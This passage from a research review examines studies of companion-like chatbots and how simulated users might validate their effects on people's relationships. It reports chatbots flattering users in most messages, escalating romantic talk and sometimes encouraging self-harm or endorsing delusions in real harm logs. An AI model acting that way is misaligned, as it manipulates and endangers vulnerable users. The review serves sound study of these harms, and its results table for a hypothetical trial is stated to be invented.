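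For the check with people, the researchers used two sets of instructions to create two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one that scored high on AnthroBench and one that scored low. Each of 1,101 adults talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes and rated how human it seemed. The high-scoring version averaged 4 out of 5, and the low-scoring version averaged 3.25. If you picked one user of each version at random, the user of the high-scoring version would give the higher rating about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

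Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and software scored how far each description treated it as a person. The researchers report a significant difference in these scores too. However, if the test included all 1,101 descriptions, its published statistic implies that users of the more human-like version scored higher only 52 per cent of the time. That could be chance, so the ratings are stronger evidence.

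AnthroBench therefore predicted the direction of the difference but not its size. It also scored only the chatbot's replies, so the study did not test whether simulated users react as people do. A chatbot can also seem human without changing anyone's relationships.

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a different method and found effects in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 conversations. In most of them, the chatbot had one companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user or claiming to have feelings. In the larger of two studies, 3,646 people in four countries read some of the transcripts. Companion-like behaviour made the chatbot seem slightly less human (by about 0.06 on a five-point scale) and slightly less likeable (0.04).

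Ibrahim and colleagues compared two extremes, while Anthis and colleagues added one behaviour at a time to an ordinary chatbot. Some of the added behaviours were odd, such as calling a stranger "my darling". The most important difference between the studies may be that the people in *CompanionSim* read someone else's conversation. A reader may dislike a reply that would comfort the person who received it, so readers' ratings of simulated conversations are a doubtful guide to how users would feel.

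### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful human data for checking a simulation, because the study varied the AI's behaviour in steps. It used five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, made by changing the model's internal activity, that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

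| Participants' rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |

A simulation should also reproduce how these effects vary with the strength of the behaviour. Real people found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. If simulated people kept liking the chatbot more as it became more relationship-seeking, the simulation would fail this test even if their average ratings were right.

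Changes over time provide another check. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher on how engaging they were in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A simulated person who does not know that the study is about to end has no reason to show the same rise.

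Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but the memory made no clear difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. If memory alone made an assistant much more appealing in a testbed, that result would conflict with the trial, at least for short daily chats.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the AI once and returned a month later, which provides a comparison for the four weeks of regular use. Regular use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. But most of the measures in the table concern the person's bond with the AI, so they provide little evidence about a bond with a sister.

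### Loneliness, socialising and quarrels

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured contact with other people. They randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

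By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose friend moved away halfway through the month might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more for that reason.

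Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text and found, after adjusting for daily use, that voice users were less dependent on the chatbot than text users. But voice also made people talk for longer, about 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for daily use removes any effect that voice has through this extra time. A simulation that lets people choose how long to talk should therefore be compared with the unadjusted difference between the groups.

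In the sisters' case, the closest human evidence is still the work on flattering advice described at the start. A simulation checked against Cheng and colleagues' experiment would have to include its disapproving AI, because the experiment had no neutral one.

The three-week trial of flattery is a stricter check because a simulation must match both the one outcome that changed and the outcomes that did not.

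### Is there a rebound after people stop?

A week with a companion followed by a week without one may have different effects from two weeks of continuous use. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who already used role-play companions. Participants chatted with AI characters for seven days, then stopped for seven days. They filled in a depression questionnaire at the start and after each week.

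The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety. Depression scores fell during the week of use in the two groups that began with the highest scores. In one of these, the Mild Distress Group, scores rose again after the companion was gone.

This rebound is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. The Mild Distress Group had only ten people. Deng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.040 for the rise, but their test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to about 0.29. The earlier fall is also uncertain, because people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to keep the companion for the second week.

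People's existing AI companions may also affect how they respond to a new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 companion users chat once a week for four weeks with the same generic chatbot. From the third week, users' views of the chatbot began to move closer to their views of their own companions. This suggests that a simulated person's profile should include any past use of AI companions, although the experiment did not compare different AI behaviours.

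In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and found that people linked disruption of their lives, including their offline relationships, to AI coaches and guardians more often than to other kinds of companion. People who post about their companions are not typical users, and their accounts cannot establish the cause. Still, a test that covered only romantic companions might miss this kind of harm.

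### Bots in human groups

Most of these studies rely on what people say about themselves. Earlier experiments put simple bots or robots into groups and watched how the people treated one another.

In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment with networks of 20 players, who each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Some networks included three bots. When the bots held central positions and occasionally chose at random, the typical group solved the puzzle in less than half the time. The bots also changed how the people played with each other. In a 2020 experiment by the same researchers, bots that changed who was connected to whom raised cooperation in a public goods game from about 60 to 79 per cent.

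Margaret Traeger and colleagues studied conversation in 51 groups, each with three people and a robot, during 30 rounds of a collaborative game. In some groups the robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting a mistake. People in those groups talked more with one another than people whose robot made neutral remarks or stayed silent.

These experiments predate today's chatbots, but their bots followed simple rules, so researchers could copy the bots exactly and use language models to simulate only the people. If the simulated players did not talk more around the vulnerable robot, the cause would be the simulated people or their surroundings, not a change in the AI under test. A match with the original results would be less informative if the models' training data included descriptions of the experiments.

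### What real transcripts add

Because researchers cannot run an experiment to make people delusional, one alternative is to study conversations that have already gone badly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as one for the chatbot claiming to be sentient. Its labels agreed moderately well with human raters' labels (kappa of 0.57).

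The chatbots flattered users in more than 70 per cent of their messages, though the same paper elsewhere puts the figure at more than 80 per cent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. This could mean romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already deeply involved are more likely to bring it up.

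The chatbots responded inconsistently to signs of danger. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17 per cent in one place and 33.3 per cent in another.

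Transcripts also show what a realistic simulation has to include. Half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a few very long conversations make up much of the material. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations. A simulation that gave memory only to the chatbot would miss this, because the user carried the relationship from one chat to the next.

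However, all the logs come from people who reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Without similar logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell which features of these conversations contributed to the harm.

*DelusionEval* uses this material to compare chatbots by asking a new model to reply to each user message in 589 excerpts from real conversations. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original conversations. But GPT-4o, which had produced most of the originals, showed it in only 50.3 per cent of its replies when rerun. The researchers had picked the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so any model was likely to do somewhat better. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun than with the original conversations.

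A longer conversation history also made some replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A simulation that starts each test with an empty conversation could miss this effect.

Even so, a replay cannot show how the person would have fared with a different AI. *DelusionEval* scores each new reply and then discards it, because the user's next message was a response to the old one. If the new chatbot had disagreed at the start, the user might have calmed down, argued or switched to another product. Researchers could check whether a simulated user writes roughly what the real user wrote next, but that would test only simulated reactions to the original chatbot, because the transcript contains no reactions to a different one.

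### A validation study with numbers

That missing comparison requires a new experiment. Researchers could recruit adults who have recently quarrelled with a friend or relative, and randomly assign each of them one of five assistants to use for three weeks. One assistant would be neutral, one would flatter the user, one would disapprove of the user, one would act like a close friend, and one would encourage the user to contact the other person. The main outcome would be willingness to make amends, on a scale from 0 to 100.

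The researchers simulate the same three weeks and publish their predictions before the trial begins. They use a new trial because a recent language model may have learned the results of public trials in training, although checking the simulation against those would be cheaper.

If willingness has a standard deviation of 20 points and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point effect, they need 2 × 7.84 × 20² / 4² = 392 people per assistant. With 400 per assistant, or 2,000 in total, each measured effect has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. This is close to the size of the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, so it is feasible. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

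| Assistant, compared with neutral | Predicted effect | Measured effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters | −12 | −5 | −7.8 to −2.2 |
| Disapproves | +8 | +4 | +1.2 to +6.8 |
| Acts like a close friend | −6 | −1 | −3.8 to +1.8 |
| Encourages contact | +10 | +5 | +2.2 to +7.8 |

The simulation predicts the direction of three effects correctly, and the fourth is inconclusive. It would be good at ranking the assistants, since the correlation between predicted and measured effects is 0.99. But its predictions of effect size are wrong by 5.25 points on average, which is worse than the 3.75 points from predicting no effect for any assistant.

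Multiplying every prediction by 0.43 would reduce the average error to less than 1 point. But the researchers chose that number to fit these results, so they would have to test it on new behaviours. Testing more behaviours would help more than adding people, because four comparisons are very few for judging a simulation.

The trial should also include the other person in the quarrel, if they agree. For example, a participant's sister could report whether the participant called and whether the call helped. Her consent matters because the assistant could affect her too.

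### Why not repeat it with children or people in crisis?

An adult can consent to a three-week trial of an assistant that may slightly harm a friendship. The researchers can explain the risk, watch for distress and stop the trial if necessary. A young child cannot judge that risk, and a parent's permission does not make it acceptable to give the child an assistant that the researchers expect to be harmful. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh the risk or withdraw in time.

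Existing studies reflect these limits. Deng and colleagues accepted only adults and excluded people with serious mental health conditions or in psychiatric treatment. Kirk and colleagues studied adults and monitored them continuously. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the people whom vulnerability personas represent.

Serious harm is also rare, which makes a direct test even harder to justify. Suppose one person in 1,000 attempts suicide during a month with a safer chatbot, and two in 1,000 do so with a worse one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 23,500 people per chatbot. If the researchers were right to suspect that one chatbot was worse, about 23 more people would attempt suicide in that group than in the other.

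Researchers also can't assume that a simulation validated on healthy adults will work for everyone else. Even in ordinary shopping tasks, simulated customers matched some groups of real customers better than others. In the invented trial, the simulation overstated the effects on adults by a factor of more than two. It might underestimate the effects on a lonely 13-year-old, and multiplying its predictions by 0.43, the correction for adults, would then make a dangerous assistant look safe.

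Researchers can still test protective changes in these groups under clinical supervision. For example, they could compare a chatbot's usual safeguards with an added feature that helps a teenager contact a trusted adult, provided they had good reason to think neither version was worse than the care the teenager would otherwise get. They could first use a simulation to predict the benefit. Companies could also share anonymised records of harm and near misses, as Moore and colleagues recommend. Those records would show whether the simulated situations occur in real life, but comparisons between people who chose different chatbots, or used them for different reasons, would still not be fair.
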